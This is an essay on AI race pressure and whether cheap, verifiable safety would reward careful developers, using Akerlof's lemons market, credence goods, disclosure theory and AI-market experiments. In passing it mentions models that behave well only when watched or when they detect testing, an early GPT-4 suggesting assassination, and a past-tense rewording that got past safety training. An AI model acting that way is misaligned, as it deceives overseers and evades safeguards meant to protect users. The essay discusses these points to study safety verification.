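# Whether cheap, verifiable safety would neutralize AI race pressure

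## The claim that unverifiable safety, not competition, makes AI races dangerous

In an AI race, several companies or countries each try to be first with a more capable AI system. Most people who write about the risks of AI consider such a race dangerous in itself, because whoever stops to make a system safe falls behind those who don't. According to a rival account, competition does harm only because outsiders cannot see how safe a system is, and the same competition would favour safe systems if outsiders could check their safety cheaply.

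Suppose two companies are about to release rival systems at the same price. The first spent four months looking for ways its system might deceive users or help criminals, and fixed what it found. The second skipped most of that work and spent the four months making its system better at writing software. Each publishes a long document describing its testing as thorough. A hospital choosing between them can compare the prices, the documents and the quality of the systems' work, and the second company matches or beats the first on all three. The hospital might gladly have paid more for the safer system, but it can't find out which one that is.

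The careful company was working on alignment, which *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, defines as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Propensity is separate from capability, so a system that can write malicious software may never do it, or may do it only for a user with a plausible story. A customer who watches the system answer a hundred ordinary questions will not learn which.

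Developers cannot look the answer up either, because they train a system on huge amounts of data instead of writing rules for its behaviour, and the result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that companies and governments can test a model beforehand but "there's no way to be sure" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it.

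There are ways to learn more about whether a system is safe. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might send it a thousand differently worded requests for help with a poison and count how often it complies. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings instead of only its outputs, and might one day distinguish a model that refuses on principle from one that refuses because it detects that it is being tested. A safety case organizes such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, such as answering patients' questions under a nurse's supervision. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have written safety cases for decades, but the practice is only a few years old for the most capable AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) attempts to rethink the practice's foundations.

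A system has verifiable safety when someone other than the developer can check its safety before anyone uses it and knows how often the check is wrong. This requires much more than being safe. The careful company's system is safer than its rival's, but hardly any of that safety is verifiable.

### Two explanations of the same corner-cutting

The usual explanation borrows from the economics of patent races, where whoever finishes first gets the largest reward. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a company that speeds up by spending less on safety, security and the study of its product's effects. This improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they have reason to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that once all the companies have done this, their relative positions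 are roughly unchanged, but each is spending less on safety than it would have liked.

How hard a race pushes in this direction depends on race pressure, meaning how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each extra unit of effort spent on speed or capability instead of something else. If a lottery picked the winner, race pressure would be zero, however valuable the win. It is also close to zero for a developer so far ahead or behind that more effort wouldn't change the outcome. Pressure is highest when two developers are level. The prize is what a developer gains by finishing before its rivals, beyond the ordinary value of the product.

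People inside the companies describe their situation this way. Amodei said in a podcast interview that Anthropic works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes things harder for it (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic loosened its own safety commitments in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not.

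The reversed explanation starts from the fact that the careful company in this story gets nothing for its four months. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask why drug companies, which also gain a great deal from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that in older industries regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have made companies bear more of the cost of their safety failures. It is hard to see how any of these could work unless somebody can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A regulator needs trial results, a court needs to trace the injury to the pill, and a customer needs at least a reputation to go by. On the reversed explanation, AI developers cut corners because nobody can tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, and competition only spreads the corner-cutting from one company to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*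 (2026) is more guarded but leaves room for this explanation. It says that competition does not always reduce safety, and that incentives, liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

A little arithmetic shows where the two explanations part. Let R be what a developer gains when outsiders take its system to be the safer one. Let S be the safety cost: the money, delay and lost capability that go into making a system safe. Let C be the checking cost, which is what it costs to produce evidence of safety that an outsider will accept. Finally, let q be how much more often a safe system passes the outsiders' check than an unsafe one does. Being careful pays when

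q × R > S + C

A check that every system passes has a q of zero, no matter how much work went into it. Suppose that R is 50, S is 30 and C is 5. If 95% of safe systems and 85% of unsafe systems pass the check, q is the difference, 0.1. The careful company then spends 35 (S + C) to earn 5 (qR), and would have done better to be hasty. If the check improves so that only 5% of unsafe systems pass, q rises to 0.9 and the careful company earns 45 for the same outlay, even though the competition hasn't changed.

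This example illustrates the reversed explanation with numbers chosen to fit it. Race pressure raises S, because a four-month delay loses a company more when the rival is close and the prize is large. If the prize grows enough to push S up to 70, the careful company makes a loss even with the excellent check, earning 45 for an outlay of 75. Both explanations can therefore be true of the present, when q is low and S may also be high, but they differ on what would happen if q rose.

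### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the reversed explanation and the hope that people attach to it rest on six premises.

1. Buyers, governments or developers themselves would choose the safer system if they could tell it apart at little extra cost.
2. Today they cannot tell it apart.
3. That is why cutting safety costs a developer nothing.
4. Researchers can make safety cheap to check.
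5. The safety that outsiders can check is the safety that matters.
6. The gain from showing safety would then exceed the gain from arriving earlier.

If all six premises hold, race pressure pushes developers toward safety. A developer that wants to win has to show that its system is safe, so it shifts some of the effort it now spends on speed to safety and proof. The following sections test the premises, beginning with an old result in economics that sellers end up withdrawing good products from a market when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

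Premises 1 to 3 are a diagnosis and premises 4 to 6 are a forecast, and a person can accept the first without the second. Premise 2 has fairly direct support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable versions on benchmarks, the standard tests that buyers use to compare models. A hospital that chose by benchmark score could have bought either. Developers know more than the hospital because they know what data they trained on, what problems came up and how the model did on internal evaluations, and much of that stays inside the company.

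Premise 3 is the causal claim, and it could be false even if premise 2 is true. Safety may go unrewarded because nobody can see it, or because the people it protects are not the people who pay. For example, a woman whose face ends up in a fabricated intimate image was never a customer of the company whose system made it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers' private information and market failures separately, and it puts the trade-off between speed and safety under market failures. If that classification is right, better information alone would leave much of the trade-off in place.

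Premise 5 is needed because developers will improve whatever the check measures. If the check covers rude answers but not deception, competition selects for polite systems, whether or not they deceive. Premise 6 compares two amounts, so it can fail simply because the prize is very large. A developer that expects to earn ten times as much by launching in March as by launching in July will not wait for a certificate, even a cheap and accurate one, unless someone with authority requires it.

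### Cheap safety and checkable safety

Safety can be cheap without being verifiable, though the two are often discussed together. A low safety cost helps even when nobody can check anything, since a developer that gives up almost nothing by being careful has little reason to rush. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) defends a similar position, using the common term "alignment tax" for what is here called safety cost. The usual worry is that a developer with even a small tax will lose to a developer with none. The essay argues that this would be true in an efficient market, but that the early market for very capable AI is likely to be extremely inefficient, so a company could bear a small tax and survive. It adds that some dangerous abilities are worth nothing to customers. Many stories of catastrophe involve a machine that plans over billions of years, and no business today would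 pay extra for that over a machine with a much shorter horizon.

Neither point concerns proof, but the reversed explanation requires it. That explanation also requires low costs, because premise 1 refers to telling systems apart "at little extra cost". The table separates these two requirements.

| | Outsiders can check it fairly cheaply | Outsiders can hardly check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low safety cost** | Filters that block help with biological weapons | Training a system not to plan decades ahead |
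| **High safety cost** | Guarding a model's files to a standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers | Aligning a system whose work no human can follow |

Anthropic (2026) describes these filters in the post that introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules tying stronger safeguards to more capable models. The company built classifiers, small programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and reports that its safeguards as a whole came at a reasonable cost. An outsider can attack such a filter and count how often it fails, but the count covers only the attacks the outsider thinks to try. Researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

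In the planning example, buyers may be unable to tell whether a company has made its system safer. If *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* is right, shortening a system's planning horizon costs almost nothing. But on a task that takes an afternoon, a system that plans only for that afternoon may behave exactly like one that plans for a century. A careful company could therefore make the change, announce it truthfully and get no credit from buyers.

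Security, by contrast, is harder to achieve than to inspect. Anthropic quotes a report from the research institute RAND on the strictest of its security levels, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. An inspector can at least check a developer against a published standard item by item. This is the weakest of the four examples, because a developer could pass every item and still fail to stop an attack.

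The last cell covers systems more capable than their supervisors. In his 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner imagines a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for any human to understand. Current alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does. When people can no longer do that, the developer needs new methods to make the system safe and separate ones to show that it is safe.

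Checking safety takes time as well as money. Anthropic tested whether its models could really help somebody make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests of this ability, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It therefore supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies are expensive and take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so buyers learn only about an older model.

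Research can also lower the safety cost without making safety easier to verify, or the reverse. Better alignment methods, for example, may not help an outsider check whether a system is safe. Better interpretability might let an outsider see that neither of two systems is safe.

### Who has to be convinced

Safety has to be proven to someone, and premise 1 names several candidates who want different things. The developer is the least obvious of them, but even a developer can lack evidence about its own product. Anthropic says that some of its models clearly approached the danger thresholds it had set in advance, and that it remained substantially uncertain whether they had crossed them. It added the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made for a weak case when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to act. If a developer could see for itself that a system was dangerous,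 some of the corner-cutting might stop even if no customer or official found out, because the danger would also threaten its staff and their families. No one knows how much would stop.

A buyer such as the hospital needs to know which of two systems is safer for its own purposes, not whether either is safe in an absolute sense. Finding out must also cost less than the difference in safety is worth to the buyer. Most buyers will never run an evaluation themselves, so they would rely on a rating or a certificate, and therefore on whoever issues it.

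A government that licenses AI systems needs evidence that they meet a set standard, while an insurer needs to know how often systems fail and how much the failures cost, so that it can set a premium. Both can reward safety that no buyer cares about, but only to the extent that they can verify it. *Both eyes open* (2023) models competing AI companies in which some firms always build safely, some never do, and some do so only when they see that regulators have invested in high-quality vetting. The model assumes that premise 1 holds for this third group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a further problem for insurers, which is that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread over the companies that make, adapt and use a model.

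If the careful company could see that its hasty rival was also taking four months, it would lose nothing by taking them too. Rivals therefore need to verify each other's conduct, above all the pace of work inside the company, which even a flawless test of the finished product would not reveal. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the tools for this. Amodei (2026), in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. His precedent is bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. But developers are least willing to share information with rivals. They keep their training data and methods private partly for sound reasons, to protect their intellectual property and the security of their models, so a company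 may never let a competitor read the evidence that would settle a regulator's doubts.

### The versions and their holders

No author defends all six premises in the form above. Several people accept a similar argument but rely on different parts of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 version of the argument relies on governments and public opinion, and hardly on buyers. He addresses readers who want to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and who especially want to beat China. He expects the public to wake up abruptly, as Americans did to covid, when the country went from paying little attention in February 2020 to lockdown a few weeks later. He thinks nobody will let a company deploy a system that people widely believe has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, just as no drug regulator would approve a medicine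 with that risk. Since current alignment methods will not work on systems smarter than their supervisors, he argues, the "binding constraint" on using an AGI may turn out to be the ability to align it. The solution must also be clear enough to command a consensus, because people will not accept "probably not" when they ask whether the system will run amok.

Aschenbrenner grants that the reaction may be a mess, but argues that even if it blocked deployment in only half of scenarios, alignment would still be enormously valuable commercially. This makes premise 6, the comparison between showing safety and arriving early, almost automatic, because a developer gains nothing from a system it may not deploy. The argument then depends mainly on premise 4, since somebody has to find a solution that convinces nearly everyone, and on premise 5, since a mistaken consensus would allow deployment just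 as a correct one would. The restriction also applies only to deployment. Leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they offer the public, and a developer could use its best system to build the next one without asking permission.

Events since 2023 give Aschenbrenner's argument mixed support. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that government action on safety had been slow and that policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. By then the company had released models with added safeguards while the evidence on their biological risks was still unclear, so ambiguity had not prevented deployment. But Aschenbrenner was writing about superhuman systems, and the employees' July statement suggests that worry grows as such systems get closer. In a footnote he also asks whether companies will stop sharing alignment techniques if these become a competitive advantage, which would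 be a problem for every version of the argument.

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on safety practices spreading from one company to others. The phrase goes back to Anthropic's first scaling policy of 2023. According to *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company hoped that if other developers adopted such rules, competitive incentives would go directly into solving safety problems, since a developer would have to solve them before building anything bigger. By 2024, in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei also hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains the idea most fully. He writes that it means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread it, rather than building safe AI faster than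 others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The audience here is mostly job candidates, who do not appear in premise 1 but could easily be added to it. They reward practices they can see from outside, such as a published policy or a research team, and they can see no more of the system itself than the hospital can. So the race to the top can run without premise 4, but it depends heavily on premise 5, because it makes systems safer only if the visible practices do. Those practices did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by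 November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic counts this as a success, but is disappointed that its capability thresholds did not produce agreement about the risks. It explains that the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give "dispositive answers".

Amodei does not claim premise 6. He calls the commercial race to the bottom very real and the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it. He also admits that a leading company is better able to draw others into the race to the top, but that its lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic held back its first model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race, and Amodei told CFR that this had real commercial consequences. By autumn 2026 he had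 concluded that the industry must also slow down, with governments' help. He would not need to ask for that if he thought demonstrating safety already beat arriving early.

A third line of thought, from 2024, doesn't depend on proving that AI is safe. It contrasts "alignment windfalls" with alignment taxes. Both are investments that should help align very powerful AI, but a tax lowers a company's profits over the next three to twelve months, while a windfall raises them. The usual example of a windfall is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. This training is expensive, but it pays for itself because the raw model is a liability. An early version of GPT-4 without it suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. Another example is Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits a question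 into small steps, each of which a person can supervise. Its users stake their reputations on its answers, so making it more trustworthy also makes it more profitable.

Where there is a windfall, the developer is careful because carefulness sells, and nobody has to certify anything. In the inequality, S is negative, so premises 2, 3 and 4 are no longer needed. The argument still needs a version of premise 5, that the safety that comes with usefulness is the safety that matters. Advocates of windfalls make only modest claims about this. They list several things that still look like taxes, including keeping an AI system from seeking power, and want regulation for those. They also note that start-ups plan only a month or two ahead and look for windfalls only among methods they already know.

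A bolder thesis, sometimes called alignment by default, comes in three strengths. The strongest form holds that ordinary training methods will produce aligned AI without special effort. The weakest holds that familiar regulation, such as liability law and compulsory audits, will close any remaining gap. The middle form, the market thesis, holds that companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products will solve alignment as a by-product, without government involvement. It requires premises 1, 5 and 6 in full, with buyers as the only audience. It also requires premise 2 to stop being true through customers' experience alone.

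An unreliable model annoys customers within hours, and its maker hurries to fix it, as Adler concedes even in *Don't rely on a race to the top*. But companies are paid for systems that appear to do what users want. When a model invents citations, users find out quickly and publicly. If a model behaves well only while it is weak or being watched, they might not find out until the damage is done, and until then the market would be paying for the appearance of good behavior.

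In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an April article, Will Rinehart (2026) replies to a listener who feared that companies would skimp on testing to release sooner. He argues that the same pressure has already created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system draws another into long, realistic scenarios and a third scores how the second behaves, and he reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025. The argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that a society discovers what is safe through trial and correction, and that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, halting the search because the next step might be dangerous would mean giving up the knowledge needed to handle the danger.

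For Rinehart, then, competition itself brings about premise 4, cheaper checking. He also needs premise 5, or falling scores would mean little, and he needs testing and repair to keep up with capability, which he calls an open question. He doesn't need premise 3, since the developers he describes were investing in safety before any outsider could verify the result. But this also weakens his case, because the people who used the scores were largely the developers' own staff. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, on how useful the scores were for the company's internal efforts. Leike's team may have wanted an aligned model for its own reasons, in which case competition didn't cause its work on safety. Rinehart also reports that Google and OpenAI made significant progress while xAI was "a different story altogether", although all of these companies were in the same race.

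## How buyers who cannot check safety drive safe products out

According to premises 2 and 3, outsiders cannot tell which AI system is safer, so a developer loses nothing by cutting corners. The economic reasoning that connects the two premises comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example because they are easy to picture.

Somebody who buys a new car does not know whether it is a good one or a lemon, meaning a bad car. After a year of driving, the owner has a fair idea, but a stranger who might buy the car second-hand does not. Good used cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. The owner of a good car would get less than it is worth and may well keep it. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less, and then the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

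Akerlof's model shows that this can stop trade entirely. The quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. It is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars stop selling, the average quality falls to 0.375 and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth only three-quarters of it to buyers, so no cars are sold.

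If buyers could see the quality and had enough money, all the cars would sell. They would also sell if owners knew as little as buyers, because no owner would know to hold back a good one. Owners hold back good cars because they know more than buyers about quality. AI developers also know more than their buyers, at least about how much care they took.

An AI developer decides how safe to make its system, whereas a used car's quality is already fixed when its owner sells it. If buyers don't reward care, the developer can stop being careful and stay in the market. Akerlof also describes this incentive. When buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, most of the return on one seller's good quality is spread across everyone who sells that kind of product. That is premise 3 in economic terms, and it doesn't involve a race. A company with no rivals could save the same money through carelessness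 without lowering its price. This favours the reversed explanation, at least for the part of carelessness that comes from buyers' ignorance.

### Safety that stays hidden after the sale

Markets have defences against lemons. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, hotel and restaurant chains, and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a bad product by buying elsewhere next time, but only if they notice that it is bad.

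Economists sort products by when buyers find out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which people inspect before they buy, and wine, which they judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after the purchase. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes that had nothing wrong with them, the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver can't tell from using them whether the repair was needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives this example, along with that of a patient who feels fine after having a healthy appendix removed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry, after paying,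 that they paid for nothing.

Protection against rare disasters is a credence good because people usually see no disaster whether or not they have it. Suppose a careless system has a 1% chance each year of failing catastrophically at any given hospital, and a careful system has a 0.1% chance. After three years, 97% of hospitals with the careless system and 99.7% of those with the careful one will have seen no such failure. A hospital that started with even odds on which system it had bought, and has seen no failure, should now put the chance that it has the careful one at 50.7%. It would need about 300 years without a failure to be 95% confident that its yearly risk is below 1%.

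If 300 hospitals pooled their records, they would have enough data in one year. This would help with failures that strike one hospital at a time, although developers replace their models so often that the records might describe a system no longer on sale. It wouldn't help with a disaster that strikes everybody at once, such as an epidemic started with a system's advice, because there aren't many similar cases to count. A single failure is also weak evidence that a system is unsafe, since even a carefully built system will occasionally fail.

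Users quickly notice some safety faults, such as invented citations and insults, so developers who care about their reputation have a reason to fix them. Reputation gives the least protection against rare failures, where the stakes are highest, because a system's everyday behaviour reveals so little about them.

### What a certificate may cost

A simple example shows how safe systems disappear and what would bring them back. Suppose buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 60. A safe system costs 70 to supply and an unsafe one 45, and one system in five is safe. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 68 for a system (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60).

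At that price a safe supplier loses 2 on every sale, so it either leaves the market or turns careless and saves 25 per system. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems are left, and competition among the remaining suppliers pushes the price down to 45. Each buyer then gains 15. They would each gain 30 from a safe system sold at its cost of 70, but no supplier offers one.

A somewhat larger share of safe systems wouldn't change this. If one in four were safe, buyers would pay up to 70, which just covers a safe supplier's costs. But an unsafe supplier could then sell its system openly as unsafe for 45 and leave the buyer 15 better off. To match that offer, a system of unknown safety selling for 70 would have to be worth 85 on average, so five in eight systems would have to be safe.

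Now suppose a trusted laboratory certifies safe systems, and only those, at a cost of k per system sold. Competition brings the price of a certified system down to 70 + k, so the buyer gains 30 − k.

| | Cost to supply | Value to the buyer | Buyer's gain at a competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe system, no certificate | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Safe system, certificate costs 5 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
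| Safe system, certificate costs 20 | 90 | 100 | 10 |

Buyers choose the safe system when the certificate costs 5 but the unsafe one when it costs 20, even though the certificate is never wrong, everybody trusts it and everybody would prefer a safe system at the same price. The safe system wins only if the certificate's cost, k, is below 15, so verifiable safety still loses if the certificate is too expensive. The earlier inequality gives the same threshold, since with R = 40, S = 25, C = k and q = 1, being careful pays when 40 > 25 + k.

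The size of k depends on how many customers share the cost. An evaluation that costs 10 million adds 5 to the price if the developer has two million customers and 100 if it has 100,000. Certification can therefore favour large developers over small ones. Akerlof had a related worry that the institutions that arise to counter lemons are by nature large and can become concentrations of power. Sales lost while waiting for the certificate also add to k.

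A cheap certificate can still fail if it is inaccurate. Suppose every supplier takes the test, and all the safe systems and some of the unsafe ones pass. Unsafe suppliers that pass can then charge the price of a safe system without paying to make theirs safe. If the certificate costs 5, safe suppliers win only if fewer than one in twelve unsafe systems pass. At exactly one in twelve, three-quarters of the certified systems are safe, so a certified system is worth 90 on average, sells for 75 and leaves the buyer 15 better off, the same as an unsafe one. If one in three unsafe systems passes, a certified system is worth only about 77 on average, and safe suppliers lose even when the certificate is free.

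A certificate also changes how buyers see everyone who doesn't have one. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can leave a market worse off overall than no certification if it is costly, or if it is free but inaccurate enough. Once certified products are separated out, the average quality of the rest falls, which can push out good producers who are uncertified. A small, careful AI developer that can't afford the certificate would look worse to buyers than it did before the certificate existed.

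Suppliers can sometimes do without a certificate by promising to pay for failures. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, analyses this for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. Suppose the gap of 40 between the two systems in the example is the average cost of the unsafe one's failures. An unsafe supplier that promises full compensation must set aside 40 on top of its 45, so it must charge 85. A safe supplier can make the same promise and charge 70. With the promise, either system is worth 100 to buyers, so they take the cheaper one without needing to know which is safe.

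A warranty helps buyers identify careful developers only if buyer and seller can both recognise a failure and the seller can pay for it. A hospital could probably collect if a system deleted its records. But if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, the hospital could recover no more than the company had left. A careless developer can therefore offer the same warranty against catastrophe as a careful one at little extra cost, so buyers cannot use it to tell them apart. People outside the sale have no warranty at all. Even for ordinary products, Grossman found it surprising that sellers did not use warranties more.

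### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman's article also has a more hopeful result, which would make compulsory testing unnecessary. He imagines a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave information off the label but may not lie. If he writes "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. The buyer also concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to write the true number.

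The same thing would happen among AI developers. Suppose buyers would value five developers' systems at 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 if they knew how safe each one was, and every developer can prove its system's safety for free. If none of them publishes a proof, buyers pay the average, 80. The developer of the best system can therefore gain 20 by publishing. The average of the remaining four is then 75, so the developer of the system worth 90 publishes too. The average falls to 70, then to 65, as the developers of the systems worth 80 and 70 publish in turn. Only the worst system is left without a proof, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

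The outcome is almost the opposite of Akerlof's, although the sellers have the same private knowledge, because here they can prove what they know. Grossman shows that this holds even for a seller with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may hide facts from a customer but may not misstate them. The customer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman hides is bad, and the salesman's best reply is to hide nothing. Harbaugh and To note that the result has informed long debates over whether governments should make disclosure compulsory. If it held for AI safety, a free and trustworthy test would be enough to make developers publish their results voluntarily, because buyers would treat any developer that did not publish as dangerous.

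Sellers often don't behave like this. One of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), is why voluntary unravelling fails. The unravelling result assumes that proof is free, sellers do not lie and buyers understand what a seller's silence implies, and each of these assumptions can be false.

If proof costs something, unravelling stops partway. Suppose it costs each of the five developers 12. The developer with the 100 still gains by publishing, because it nets 88 instead of the 80 it would earn by staying silent. The developer with the 90 then nets 78 by publishing instead of 75. The average of the remaining three is 70, so the developer with the 80 would pay 12 to gain 10. It stays silent, and so do the two below it. Buyers then cannot tell a fairly safe system from the worst one, and the developer in the middle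 has no reason to be safer than the worst. Grossman himself says that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and for that reason asks readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with extreme caution.

If sellers can get away with lying, a developer can claim that a system worth 60 is worth 100. Buyers then learn nothing from such claims, and the market goes back to the one Akerlof described. Laws against false claims help, as do outside certifiers if they are honest. *Regulating Product Communication* acknowledges that firms or their certifiers may lie despite regulators' efforts.

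A developer can also mislead without lying. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the customer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose an AI developer runs forty safety tests and publishes the ten best results. An alert buyer would assume the other thirty were no better than the worst of those ten, but wouldn't know how much worse they were. A buyer who doesn't know about the other thirty would be badly misled.

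Silence is also hard to interpret when a seller may lack the information buyers want. The basic result assumes buyers know that the seller has it. If some sellers don't, those with bad results can stay silent and appear not to have it either, so buyers cannot safely assume the worst about every silent seller. This is a serious obstacle for AI, where even Anthropic has been unsure whether its own models had crossed its danger thresholds. It also gives developers a reason not to test for some dangers, because a company that never tests can truthfully say it has no bad result to hide.

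Buyers may also want different things. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when a product has several qualities and customers disagree about their importance, a firm may withhold information even when disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. One hospital may want a system that refuses doubtful requests, while another finds the refusals a nuisance. The second hospital wouldn't take a seller's silence about refusals as bad news.

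Buyers also have to consider the seller's motives, and AI systems that buy for people may do this poorly. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four sellers and four buyers were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each buyer had either a small problem or a big one without knowing which, and the seller chose between a cheap treatment that solves only small problems and an expensive one that solves both. In some markets, buyers could verify which treatment they had received. In theory, this is enough for honest trade, because buyers can pick a seller who makes the same profit on both treatments and so has no reason to choose the wrong one. The market's total income should then be 24, compared with 12 without verification.

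The simulated buyers focused on how low prices were and paid little attention to what those prices implied about the seller's motives. Over 16 rounds, verification did no better than an unregulated market. In the single-round version, making sellers liable for solving the problem brought every buyer into the market. These results come from one model, and verification has helped more reliably in experiments with people. The simulations also involved a hidden diagnosis, not a published safety score. Still, a buyer that looks mainly at price might not react when a developer declines to publish a test result.

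### An experiment with lemons among AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose AI systems when some are bad. The study, dated January 2026, had 330 participants recruited online. Each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or hand the case to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

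Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. The researchers did not tell participants how many there were, but participants found out after each decision whether it had been correct. The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
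- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed every lemon. Only one group of 30 people, with nine lemons, had this.

The table gives the average gain over no disclosure for every ten decisions, out of a possible 300 coins.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 coins | not tested |
| 6 | 24 coins | not tested |
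| 9 | 8 coins (could be chance) | 91 coins |

Partial disclosure therefore produced a little over one extra correct answer in ten when lemons were rare, but made little difference when they were common. The score also became less informative as the number of lemons rose. With three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but with nine lemons only one in four was. Even so, an incomplete label could offset much of the loss from additional bad products. Participants who saw scores and faced six lemons earned only about 14 coins less per ten decisions than participants who saw no scores and faced three. Without scores, participants facing six lemons earned about 39 coins less than those facing three.

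The scores changed which systems people chose, but Erlei and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people delegated between no disclosure and partial disclosure, at any number of lemons. In Akerlof's argument, buyers know the average quality and stop buying when it gets too low. The participants hardly learned the average in 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. With nine lemons, a system picked at random would be right less than a quarter of the time, yet across the groups with no or partial disclosure, people still delegated about a third of their decisions. In a real market, such buyers might keep paying the sellers of lemons, so the market might not collapse as Akerlof's does.

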